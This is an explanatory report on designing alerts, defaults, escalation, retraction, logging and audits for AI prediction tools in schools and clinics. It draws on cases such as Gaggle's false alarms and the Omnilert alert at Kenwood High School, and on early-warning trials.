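Six university instructors explored the prototype for about 30 minutes, using 230 real conversations from a programming class of 22 students. They rated it an average of 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.0 for trustworthiness. Fluent but inaccurate summaries might have received the same trust score, because the instructors could not compare the summaries with the conversations. The study did not measure the summaries' accuracy either.

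Some of the instructors noticed this problem. One wanted the option to see details for students at risk, and another suggested letting students choose how much their teachers could see. Eight students also took part and were mostly comfortable with sharing summaries. But one did not want instructors to know how many questions they had asked, and another warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism would set students against their teachers.

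Ma and colleagues suggest showing teachers summaries by default and opening more evidence case by case. A school could limit access further by showing only the few lines that led to the alert and telling the student whenever a teacher opens them. The school should not accuse anyone based on a summary alone.

### How many alerts, when and to whom

The number of alerts depends on how many pupils are at risk and how often the system repeats its alerts. Suppose eight teachers share the 80 alerts in Kieser and colleagues' example. Each gets ten, which take an hour and 40 minutes at ten minutes per alert. That is reasonable once a term. If the system makes new predictions every Monday and sends all the alerts again, it can easily cause alert fatigue, because each teacher gets 120 in a 12-week term, most of them about pupils she has already considered.

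It is better to send a second alert only when something has changed. For example, once Dana's teacher has replied to an alert, the school could pause alerts about her for four weeks unless her risk rises by more than 15 percentage points. ClassAid similarly limits the unprompted help its assistant gives students. The assistant waits two minutes after offering such help before offering more, and it responds to pauses in a student's work at most twice in five minutes.

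How quickly an alert should go out depends on how much would be lost by waiting, which is different from how high the risk is. Dana's risk of failing is high, but little will change between Thursday and Monday, so her alert can go out with the others in a weekly batch. A student who is stuck in a 50-minute lesson loses a tenth of it in five minutes. A school might set its rules like this (the table is an illustration):

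| What the system noticed | When to send the alert | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| A message that may describe a plan for self-harm | Immediately, at any hour | A trained member of staff on call |
| A pupil stuck on a task in class | Within a few minutes | The teacher in the room |
| An uncertain risk of failing a course | In the Monday batch | The subject teacher |
| A register with no entries | The same day | The school office |

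Waiting can also make an alert more reliable. ClassAid treats a student as inactive only after 240 seconds without any typing or clicking, which its designers chose to avoid false alarms about students who were reading. A weekly tool could wait until a pupil's risk has been high for two Mondays in a row, which would filter out some alerts caused by one missed quiz or a late entry in the mark book. This would delay alerts by a week, which matters little in October but could be too long just before an exam.

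If teachers have time for only ten alerts a week, alerts about uncertain passes take time from those about likely failures. Listing the two groups separately at least lets teachers choose which to spend their time on.

An alert about an uncertain prediction should go to whoever can supply the missing information. For Dana, this is her maths teacher. If the problem is an empty register, the school office can correct it without involving a teacher. Sending copies to Dana's form tutor and head of year would mean three people had to read the alert instead of one, and each might assume another had replied.

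### False alarms in school safety monitoring

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. The alerts are urgent, frequent and often wrong. They can go immediately to school staff, and sometimes to the police.

The companies rarely publish how many of their alerts are false. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be "nonissues", including more than 200 that came from homework.

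Slightly more than one alert in three was therefore worth attention, which is close to the three in eight in Kieser and colleagues' example. Nobody knows how many pupils in danger the software missed in Lawrence, because there is no list of them. Officials there say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Two false alarms for every real problem may be acceptable if each false alarm leads only to a short, friendly conversation.

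Staff called students from a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had wrongly classified their photos as nudity. The software had already deleted the photos from the students' school accounts, so only those who had kept copies on their own devices could show that the alert was wrong. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alarms, but Lurye gives no figures for the effect.

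The number of alerts also differs greatly between districts. According to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert between October 2023 and October 2024. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts in four years, or roughly one a year for every 800 pupils. Polk's count may include only the alerts serious enough to reach that programme, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a parent who knows only that a district uses Gaggle can infer very little about how often it will send an alert about a child.

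At an arts school in the Vancouver district, about one in four pupils had an alert. One of these pupils was called in to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. Pupils at an arts school may write more fiction than others do. If so, the software is flagging ordinary schoolwork, and an alert that named the assignment would let staff dismiss many of these cases without calling anyone in.

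A counsellor in the district defended false alarms because they gave her a chance to meet pupils she did not know. She could get the same benefit by inviting pupils at random, without telling them that software had found something worrying in their writing.

The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on who responds to it. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing people in a chat with friends who were teasing her, and Gaggle flagged it. The police arrested her the same morning. Her parents say in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let them speak to her until the next day. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

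The software correctly detected the words the girl had typed, but it was a mistake to treat them as a plan. The surrounding messages would have helped a reader see that they were a joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended, which is to find early warning signs and step in before a problem reaches the police. He wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". Amy Bennett, chief of staff at Lightspeed Systems, said its software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive".

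Patterson's point about the response is reasonable, but he does not address why the software raises so many false alarms. Schools may also have less freedom than he implies, because a Tennessee law passed that year requires them to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Staff who are unsure whether a message is a joke therefore have a strong reason to report it.

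A false alarm can do harm even when a health service is called instead of the police. In Polk County, alerts led the authorities to hospitalise pupils for mental health evaluations without consent in 72 cases. Some of these evaluations may have saved a life, but Lurye also quotes a lawyer who says that many children remember them as traumatic. A trained counsellor who reads the whole conversation before anyone else acts could prevent some of this harm. The counsellor would have to be available at night and at weekends, because a message about suicide needs an urgent response even when the school is closed.

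## Default outcomes, time limits and responsibility

Dana's teacher has until Friday to reply to the alert. If the teacher is ill that week and nobody replies, Dana will still either get extra help or go without it. The default outcome is the situation that holds until someone responds, and every fallback that waits for a person has one, even if nobody chose it.

If no teacher replies to an alert, the default outcome becomes the final decision. If teachers answer 15 of the 20 alerts about uncertain predictions each week, the default outcome applies to the other five.

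### Five defaults and who bears their cost

| Default | What holds until someone responds | Who bears the cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Dana carries on as before | Dana, if she is failing |
| Cautious action | Dana joins a weekly maths support group | The school, which pays for the place, and Dana, who loses an hour |
| Provisional result | An uncertain essay mark counts for now, with the label "provisional" | The pupil, if someone relies on the mark before a teacher corrects it |
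| Request for more data | Dana sits a short diagnostic test | Dana and her teacher, who spend time on it and wait for the result |
| Refusal | The school turns down a request to join the higher maths set unless a teacher approves it | The pupil, if she was ready for that set |

No action is often the default because it takes no planning. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" hours probably led to no action, since its developers left unclear what staff should do with them. Refusal can be harsher, and the automatic zeros in Texas are harsher still because no human is due to review them. Both defaults spare the institution work but burden the pupil, so a school that considers only its own workload will tend to choose them.

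The losses used earlier to set alert thresholds can also help the school choose a default. Suppose that missing a pupil who fails has a loss of 10, spread evenly over a 20-week course, or 0.5 for each week without help. A place in the support group has a loss of 0.2 a week. If the group fully prevents the loss from failing, a place is the better default when 0.5 × r > 0.2, where r is the risk of failing, so when the risk is above 40%. Dana should then get a place while the school waits for her teacher. If the group prevents only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 80%, and she should not get a place while the school waits. The school therefore needs some idea of how well its help works before it treats giving help as the cautious choice.

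### A model that can answer "to be decided"

Most systems in this field predict yes or no and withhold the prediction if their confidence is low. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, instead trained a language model to choose between "yes", "no" and "TBD" (to be decided). The training data consisted mainly of pairs of statements. For example, if the first statement is that a manager approved one new project and the second is that the manager approved all of them, the right answer to the second is TBD, because the first does not establish whether it is true. The model learns from such examples to recognise insufficient evidence, and an organisation can still add a confidence threshold.

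The model was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test pairs. It answered yes or no on 2,872 of the 14,064 pairs where the correct answer was TBD, or about 20%, and answered TBD on 9% of the pairs that had a clear answer. When it answered yes instead of TBD, its average confidence was 74%, so a threshold like the one at Dana's school would miss many of these errors.

Chandrasekaran lists four things an organisation can do with a TBD: send it to a human, ask for more evidence, escalate it or reject it by default. The organisation, not the model, chooses between them in a written policy kept separate from the model, so that anyone who reviews the system can see a change of default. A school that changed its default from "no action" to "support group" could then date the change and compare results before and after.

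The paper assumes that acting on too little evidence usually does more harm than deferring unnecessarily, since an unnecessary deferral usually leads only to a review. This holds if a reviewer is available. The tests used pairs of sentences, with no reviewers or queue, so they can't show how long a TBD would wait for review.

### When waiting is dangerous

Hospitals can't always leave an uncertain case alone until someone has time for it. Sardar, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, review models that predict whether an infection will resist a particular drug. They give four responses to an "uncertain" result:

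- order a laboratory test that exposes the bacteria to the drug
- continue with broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act against many kinds of bacteria, if a delay could kill the patient
- refer the case to a specialist in infectious diseases
- in research, check the prediction with a laboratory experiment.

The first two work best together. The antibiotics are the default, and the test provides the information needed to end it. Sardar and colleagues cite an estimate that in septic shock each hour without suitable treatment raises mortality by about 7.6%, so the default has to be a treatment. This default can also harm other people, because heavy use of broad-spectrum drugs encourages resistance. It needs an end date, or the patient may stay on the stronger drug after the test shows it is unnecessary.

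No trial has tested these four responses as a procedure, and the review calls for randomised trials that measure deaths and resistance as well as accuracy. It also describes a model that marked 12.5% of cases as uncertain. Those cases included half of the model's errors, and the other half would have triggered none of the four responses.

### Ungradable photographs in Thailand

A default that seems cautious can still put a heavy burden on the people it is meant to protect. Google developed a tool that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses there had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to a specialist elsewhere.

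Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the tool. It withheld its result if a photograph was too poor to grade. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images, but nurses often worked quickly and in rooms they could not darken. The tool rejected more than a fifth of the images.

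The default for a rejected image was referral, so the patient had to visit a specialist at another site on another day. Someone without a car or paid leave could lose a day's wages because of a blurred photograph. Nurses sometimes thought they could read the rejected image. They spent time retaking photographs, and some discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared it would cause needless hardship.

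According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the researchers then changed the default so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. Uncertain cases still went to a human, but patients did not have to travel for this review.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger study of 7,651 Thai patients, run from December 2018 to March 2020. The tool immediately gave its result and a referral recommendation, but regional retina specialists also read every image, so the tool's result was provisional whatever its confidence. Clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. Their review protected patients from the tool's confident errors as well as its uncertain ones, but the specialists had to read as many images as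 before, so the study can't show how much of their time the tool would save.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County in Maryland uses a system called Omnilert, which searches images from thousands of school cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025 it raised an alert about a 16-year-old pupil outside Kenwood High School, who had been eating a bag of crisps after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the order of events:

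| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a county police official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
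| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrives |

Officers pointed guns at the pupil, handcuffed him and searched him, as he told The Baltimore Banner. They found the crisp packet.

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* can be read as placing the cancellation after the search. In the district's timeline, the cancellation came 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. KRDO also reports that the security department had cancelled the alert and that the principal did not immediately realise this.

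The state's inspector general for education later examined how the principal missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*, 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general concluded that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that text only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

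Four current and former students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. Their complaint disputes the innocent explanation by alleging that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on this allegation. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that the complaint also gives the alert's confidence as 90%. If that is correct, this was not a low-confidence prediction, and a threshold of 70% or 80% would not have stopped the alert. Human review caught the mistake within two minutes, and the failure came afterwards, in the retraction.

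### How to retract an alert

According to the complaint, the cancellation notice went to everyone who had received the alert. That was not enough, because the correction came in a separate text and anyone who opened the link in the original message still saw a possible gunman.

A retraction should replace the alert wherever people can still open it, and anyone about to act on an alert should first confirm that it still stands. At Kenwood, the link would have opened a page headed "Cancelled at 7:06 pm by school safety: no weapon". Omnilert itself said after the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Checking before acting is necessary because people also pass alerts on in forms that no software can update. The complaint says that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot. A call from either of them to the safety team would have revealed that the alert had been cancelled.

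Cancellation is also how such alerts usually end. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required staff to inform the police, so designers should plan the cancelled state as carefully as the alarm.

Reducing the number of recipients would help too. Baltimore County says that principals receive these alerts only "for awareness purposes", but a principal who sees a possible gun outside her school will find it hard to do nothing. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Baltimore Banner that the district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting parents about toy weapons, so he may define the term narrowly. The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use the Omnilert app so that everyone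 sees them in the same format.

The same rule applies to less obvious mistakes. Suppose an empty register makes a pupil look absent for two weeks, and her form tutor rings her parents after receiving an alert. Once the school office corrects the register, the tool should withdraw the alert from every list and link. Somebody also has to tell the tutor, who has no reason to look at the alert again after acting on it.

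### Deadlines and a second person

Fewer recipients means a greater risk that the only one is away. A time limit deals with this if the school decides in advance who takes over when it expires, and what happens to the pupil then. For Dana, the rule might be:

- On Monday, her maths teacher gets the alert. The default is no action.
- If the teacher has not replied by Friday afternoon, the alert moves to the head of maths.
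- If the head of maths has not replied by the following Wednesday, Dana gets a place in the support group until someone decides otherwise.

The default becomes more cautious as the delay grows, because a failing pupil can't get back the weeks spent without help. The time limit should be shorter than the time in which the default could do serious harm. That is about a week or two for a maths course and a couple of minutes for a possible weapon.

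If the two people each reply on time to 80% of alerts, and their replies are independent, only 4% of alerts get no timely reply, which is fewer than one of the 20 each week. Their replies won't be independent in exam season, when the whole maths department is busy. A head of year or support coordinator may therefore be a better second person, even though they know less about Dana's maths.

Escalation should transfer the task instead of duplicating it, and the second person needs to see what the first one did. The principal at Kenwood in effect escalated a case that the responsible team had already closed. A message that read "reviewed by three people, cancelled" would have given her and the resource officer a reason to stop.

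### What a log should contain

Chandrasekaran proposes that each prediction leave a record of the case it concerned, the model's version, the probabilities, the threshold in force and the final outcome. With these, a reviewer can reconstruct what the software did. They don't show what a person saw or did, so a school needs to add the exact text of the alert, who received and opened it, what they decided and which default applied in the meantime. For Dana, an entry might read:

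On Monday at 08:00, version 3 of the model put Dana's risk at 55%, against a threshold of 70%. The system sent an alert to the maths teacher and saved the text. The default was no action. The teacher had not replied by Friday at 16:00, so the system moved the alert to the head of maths. At 09:10 the following Monday, the head of maths replied that Dana had covered most topics, citing marks from Dana's old school, and the alert was closed.

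The entry for Friday should not read "teacher ignored alert", because the teacher may have been ill or the message may have gone to an old address.

Records of training also matter. Baltimore County told the inspector general's investigators that administrators had received in-person training before Omnilert went live, but the investigators could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs.

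### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turn some of these practices into legal duties. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put their name on them, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The people responsible for it must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

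| Article 14(4) | At Dana's school |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | The teacher knows that the tool is weak on pupils with short records |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may follow a prediction because a machine made it |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that "55%" describes earlier pupils with similar records |
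| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can reject the prediction, and her decision stands |
| Intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | The school can switch off the Monday alerts if the data are wrong |

Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. An essay-scoring engine clearly evaluates learning outcomes. A tool that predicts failure is probably also covered if the school uses it to steer teaching or place pupils in sets. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile individuals, and predicting one pupil's performance is profiling.

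Article 26 adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use such systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for these education uses apply from 2 December 2027. Article 14 does not specify how long the overseer has to respond or what outcome should apply in the meantime, so a school could give its teachers every power in the table and still leave Dana's case open for a term.

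Article 22 of the GDPR, which is more directly relevant to defaults, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

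If a school's software refuses a pupil a place on a course unless a teacher approves it by Friday, and no teacher reviews the case, the refusal is arguably a solely automated decision, even though a human was meant to decide. A teacher who clicks "approve" on 30 cases without reading them does little to fix this, since guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful human involvement. The safest option for a school is to avoid defaults that seriously harm a pupil when nobody replies.

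### Blame for errors the system did not signal

Teachers have good reason to be wary of being made responsible for a tool's errors. Suppose the tool gives a pupil a 5% risk of failing and sends no alert, and the pupil fails. An inquiry may find that the teacher had the final say and did nothing, although the tool gave her no reason to look. Human oversight would then mainly provide someone to blame, and the response to Kenwood lends this view some support. Both Omnilert and the district said the technology had worked as intended, which directed attention to the principal's call and away from a design that let her open a cancelled alert.

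Responsibility can instead depend on what each party could know and change. The developer should be responsible for confident errors that proper testing would have revealed, and for warning schools about them. The school should be responsible for the threshold, the default, the number of alerts and the time staff have to deal with them. The teacher should be responsible for how she used the information she saw, including her own mark book. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act similarly place duties on providers and deployers, and the deployer will normally be the school or its governing authority.

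This only partly answers the objection. A school can still discipline a teacher under her contract, and it is easier to blame her for a logged "no reply by Friday" than to blame a committee for choosing a poor default. When the tool is confident but wrong, it logs no alert. Teachers would be better protected if the school set out in writing who is responsible for what before switching the tool on, and took responsibility for looking for errors among the pupils it never asked teachers to check.

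## Testing fallback procedures in use

A school can look for its tool's unnoticed errors in four stages: on past records, in a silent run alongside normal practice, in experiments with teachers, and in a trial that measures pupils' results.

### From old records to a trial

In the first stage, Dana's school runs the tool on pupils whose results it already knows. For a prediction in the third week of term, it must use only the data that existed in the third week. If a mark that a teacher corrected in May slips into the September record, the tool will look better than it is. This stage is cheap, and it gives the calibration, coverage and selective risk at every threshold. But it describes earlier pupils, and tools often do worse on later ones. An early estimate put the AUC of Wisconsin's dropout system, DEWS, at 0.86. For the pupils it went on to score, Perdomo and colleagues found 0.80. (The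 AUC here is the chance that a pupil who graduated on time had a higher score than one who did not.)

In a silent run, the tool makes its predictions every Monday, but no teacher sees them. The school learns how many alerts the tool would have sent and which registers arrive late. Because nobody acts on the predictions, the year's results also show how accurate they were. The drawback is that the tool's correct predictions bring pupils no extra help. Essay scoring avoids this problem because humans can mark every answer during the run, and pupils receive the human mark.

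Experiments with teachers show how people respond to withheld predictions and warnings, which simulations have predicted incorrectly. The results depend on the mix of correct and incorrect predictions. In several of the experiments on warnings and withheld predictions, the AI was wrong about half the time, and people may be less careful with a tool that is usually right. A school should therefore include errors at the rate it saw in the silent run, and give some teachers no predictions. A realistic error rate requires a larger experiment, because if 10% of predictions are wrong, a teacher who judges 20 pupils sees only two errors.

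Only a trial that measures pupils' outcomes can account for everything that follows an alert, including any harm from the label. Kennise Perry, a former Wisconsin pupil who thought her schools had probably considered her "high risk", objected to lists of such pupils, telling The Markup "you're already labeling them". If a label discourages pupils, the effect may appear in their results, but a test of the tool's accuracy will not detect it.

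### Errors that reviewers never see

Once a system is in use, the cases it sends to humans provide a steady supply of checked predictions, but these are weak evidence of its overall accuracy. Suppose that an exam board's system accepts 900 of its 1,000 marks and sends the 100 least confident to reviewers, who change 30. The 30% is a poor guide to how many of the other 900 marks are wrong, because the system chose the 100 for being difficult.

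If 5% of the 900 accepted marks are wrong, 45 pupils have a wrong mark that nobody has checked. If a new type of question then causes more high-confidence errors and the error rate rises to 10%, 90 of the accepted marks are wrong. The reviewers still change 30 out of 100, so the increase can't be detected from their figures.

The board needs an audit sample, a set of cases picked at random for human checking whatever the system's confidence. Texas does this with about a tenth of its test answers. To estimate the error rate among accepted marks, the board draws the sample from those marks. If their true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n of them is

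(1 − p)ⁿ.

If at least 1% of marks are wrong, the chance that an audit of 300 marks finds no errors is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A clean audit of 300 marks therefore puts the error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For a clean audit of n marks, this limit is approximately 3 / n. One error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

The limit depends on the size of the audit and barely on the number of accepted marks, as long as the audit covers only a small share of them. At three minutes each, 300 checks take 15 hours whether the board has accepted 20,000 marks or 2 million. However, a 1% error rate would mean 20,000 wrong marks out of 2 million, so a very large system justifies a larger audit.

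Auditors should mark each answer before they see the system's mark, or automation bias may be enough to make them miss its errors. Auditors also make mistakes, so another marker should settle any disputes. If auditors mark 4% of answers wrongly, they will dispute about 12 marks in 300 even when the system is always right.

A school can't check a tool's predictions of failure against the results until the end of the year, but a weekly audit can find faulty records earlier. Each Monday, Dana's school could pick five of the accepted pupils at random and ask a teacher to compare the tool's data with the mark book. If the audit covered 50 different pupils in ten weeks and found no faults, the school could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the accepted pupils' records were faulty. The audit might reveal in October, instead of July, that the tool had read a mark of 14 out of 20 as 14%.

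### When a correct alert looks false

End-of-year results can understate the precision of alerts, because a successful alert prevents the failure it predicted. Suppose that 100 pupils get an alert and 60 of them would fail without extra help. If the help enables 20 of those 60 to pass, 40 fail and the measured precision is 40%, although 60 of the alerts were right when the school sent them. If teachers had ignored every alert, the measured precision would have been 60%.

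Perdomo and colleagues say that high-risk labels should be "self-negating prophecies" for this reason. The effect can also influence the next version of a model. Each year, Wisconsin trained new DEWS models on the five most recent year groups with known graduation results. If schools had helped many of the pupils labelled high-risk to graduate, later models would have tended to predict graduation for pupils with similar records, and would have stopped identifying some who still needed help.

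DEWS scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating on time. Among White pupils with a score of about 35 out of 100, about 80% graduated on time. Help given to pupils labelled high-risk is unlikely to explain much of this 45-point gap, because the estimated effect of the label was only about 5 points.

A teacher's reply such as "I am already helping her" can't show what would have happened to the pupil without help. To estimate that, the school needs to compare her with similar pupils for whom it sent no alert.

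The most reliable way to measure both the precision of the predictions and the effect of the alerts is a lottery among the pupils who qualify for an alert. Suppose 200 pupils qualify and the school sends alerts about a random 100. If 60 of the pupils without an alert have failed by the end of the year, compared with 40 of those with one, the precision is 60% and the alerts reduced the failure rate by 20 percentage points.

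Many teachers will object to holding back a warning about a pupil who may be failing, and they are right if the school has time to help everyone, but often it doesn't. In *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*, Dee, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) studied a support programme that had about 250 places in one district and 1,005 eligible pupils, so a lottery was a fair way to choose who got a place. A school could also limit the lottery to uncertain predictions, where it doesn't know whether an alert helps, or send half of the alerts four weeks late.

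Dana's school is too small to run this trial alone. If half of the pupils with uncertain predictions fail without alerts and 40% fail with them, a trial needs about 385 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The school has 20 such pupils a year, so it would take 38 years. Schools need to run the trial together, and it is often better to randomise whole schools than individual pupils, because a teacher who gets an alert about one pupil may look more closely at the others.

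Without a lottery, researchers can compare pupils just above and just below a threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Two pupils whose scores differ by a fraction of a point are nearly alike, but only one gets the label. The researchers fit a line on each side of the threshold and measure the jump between them:

result = α + τ × label + β × distance + γ × label × distance

Here "label" is 1 for pupils who get the label and 0 for the rest, and "distance" is how far the score is from the threshold. The jump, τ, is the effect of the label on pupils near the threshold.

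In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues used only pupils within one point of the threshold in districts that logged on at least once a year. That left 1,888 pupils, from year groups totalling about 215,000, for comparing high-risk with moderate-risk labels, so the estimated effect of the high-risk label was very uncertain. A moderate-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 2 percentage points compared with a low-risk one, with an interval from −3 to 7.

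The same method could test a confidence threshold. If a group of schools hides predictions below 70% confidence, it can compare the results of pupils whose predictions had 69% confidence with those of pupils whose predictions had 71%. The group must set the threshold before anyone sees which pupils fall on each side, and nothing else should change at 70%.

### What trials in schools have found

The best-known American trial tested the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) in the 2014–15 school year. In EWIMS, a team of staff uses attendance, suspensions, grades and course credits to identify pupils at risk, then assigns help and follows their progress. For *Getting students on track for graduation* (2017), Faria, Sorensen and colleagues randomly assigned 37 high schools to start using EWIMS and 36 to wait a year. The schools had 37,671 first- and second-year pupils.

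| Share of pupils who | EWIMS schools | Waiting schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of teaching time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed one or more courses | 21% | 26% |
| Had a low grade average | 17% | 19% |
| Were suspended | 9% | 9% |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and course failure were statistically significant. Perdomo and colleagues understate the trial's results by mentioning only the improvement in absence in their summary. Evidence for ESSA's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS)* page gives an average effect size of 0.23 standard deviations. A common conversion gives the same figure for absence alone and about 0.17 for course failure. Both are large for a trial of this size. Dee and colleagues cite a review in which trials with at least 2,000 pupils had an average effect of 0.05.

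It is hard to tell how EWIMS achieved this. Nearly all the schools using it carried out little of its seven-step process, and they did not review data more often or offer more kinds of help than the waiting schools. They were more likely to have a team responsible for pupils at risk, which may have been enough to get someone to ring home about absences. Absence and course failure were also the indicators the teams monitored, and one year was too short to measure graduation.

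The study also has a conflict of interest. American Institutes for Research's *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students* states that the institute developed EWIMS and that a research laboratory there ran the study. Random assignment limits how much this could have affected the results, and the report includes the disappointing ones, but an independent repeat would still be useful.

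Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues tested a similar team model in 41 high schools in *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (2019). According to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, each school in the programme had a half-time facilitator, at a cost of about $44,000 a year including outside support. Perdomo and colleagues report that the trial's conclusions were similar to those of the EWIMS trial. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2021) describes an experiment at a large Dutch university in which student counsellors received each student's predicted risk. The predictions were accurate, but the counselling reduced neither dropout nor poor results.

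A trial in Guatemala came closer to isolating the value of the predictions. About a third of pupils there leave between primary and lower secondary school. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, divided 4,000 primary schools at random into four groups:

- no programme
- a half-day of training and a short manual on how to prevent dropout
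- the same training, plus a list of pupils whom a statistical model put at high risk
- the training and the list, plus small prompts to keep dropout in mind.

Assignment to the programme cut dropout by 1.3 percentage points on average, at a cost of less than $3 a pupil. The estimates for the three kinds of programme ranged only from 1.1 to 1.5 points, so the list made no detectable difference. This is surprising because schools seemed to need the list. When staff had previously been asked to report pupils at risk, they named fewer than 5% of those who later dropped out, though they also had to do extra paperwork for each pupil they named.

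The list may still have had a small effect. Some schools did not receive or use everything assigned to them, which made the groups more alike. The training also urged teachers to focus on pupils at risk and to judge for themselves which pupils those were. The list was therefore tested against the judgement of teachers who had just started looking for these pupils, which made it harder for the list to show a benefit.

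In Wisconsin, nobody can tell whether the predictions or the help limited the results. The state recommended that schools start with high-risk pupils but did not prescribe what to do for them, and Liu and colleagues point out that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Perdomo and colleagues also question whether individual scores were needed at all. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Within a school, the recorded facts about a pupil added little to the forecast, so the researchers argue that directing help by school and district would have raised graduation by at least as much as using individual scores. They warn against applying this finding to states with a different social geography. Directing help this way would not help Dana's teacher choose between pupils, but it gives education departments a cheaper alternative to test against a prediction tool.

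An alert helps pupils only if the support that follows it works, and the latest evidence on that support is discouraging. Dee and colleagues followed 2,528 pupils who were starting high school in two poor urban districts, all with at least two of six risk factors such as poor attendance or failed courses. A lottery decided who was offered a case manager, tutoring and contact with their family. The offer had a small and statistically insignificant effect on graduation. In one district, one year group did much better with the programme, but the next did worse. The successful group had started the programme at the beginning of high school and had received more tutoring. The pandemic does not fully explain the difference, because the groups had begun to diverge before it.

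As a rough guide,

effect of an alert = extra share of pupils who get help × effect of the help.

If a clearer warning raises the share of pupils who get help from 50% to 60%, and help cuts their risk of failure by 10 percentage points, the warning cuts the overall failure rate by 1 point. A trial would need about 39,000 pupils in each group to detect a fall in failure from 50% to 49%, but only about 385 to detect the rise in pupils getting help. A trial that compares a warning with a blank should therefore mainly measure what teachers do and for which pupils, with final results as a secondary measure.

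None of these trials varied how teachers saw uncertain predictions, and there may be no field trial that has. The Guatemala trial varied whether schools received a list of names, but the list had no warnings about uncertainty for any of them.

### Unequal withholding

An average can also hide who benefits from a fallback. Suppose that a tool makes predictions for 1,000 pupils, 200 of whom have recently arrived from other schools, and then starts to withhold the least confident:

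| | Pupils | Right before withholding | Predictions still shown | Right among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled pupils | 800 | 90% | 700 | 95% |
| Recent arrivals | 200 | 70% | 100 | 72% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 86% | 800 | 92% |

Accuracy at the school rises from 86% to 92%, but nearly all of the gain goes to settled pupils. Half of the recent arrivals no longer get predictions, and predictions for the other half are hardly better than before.

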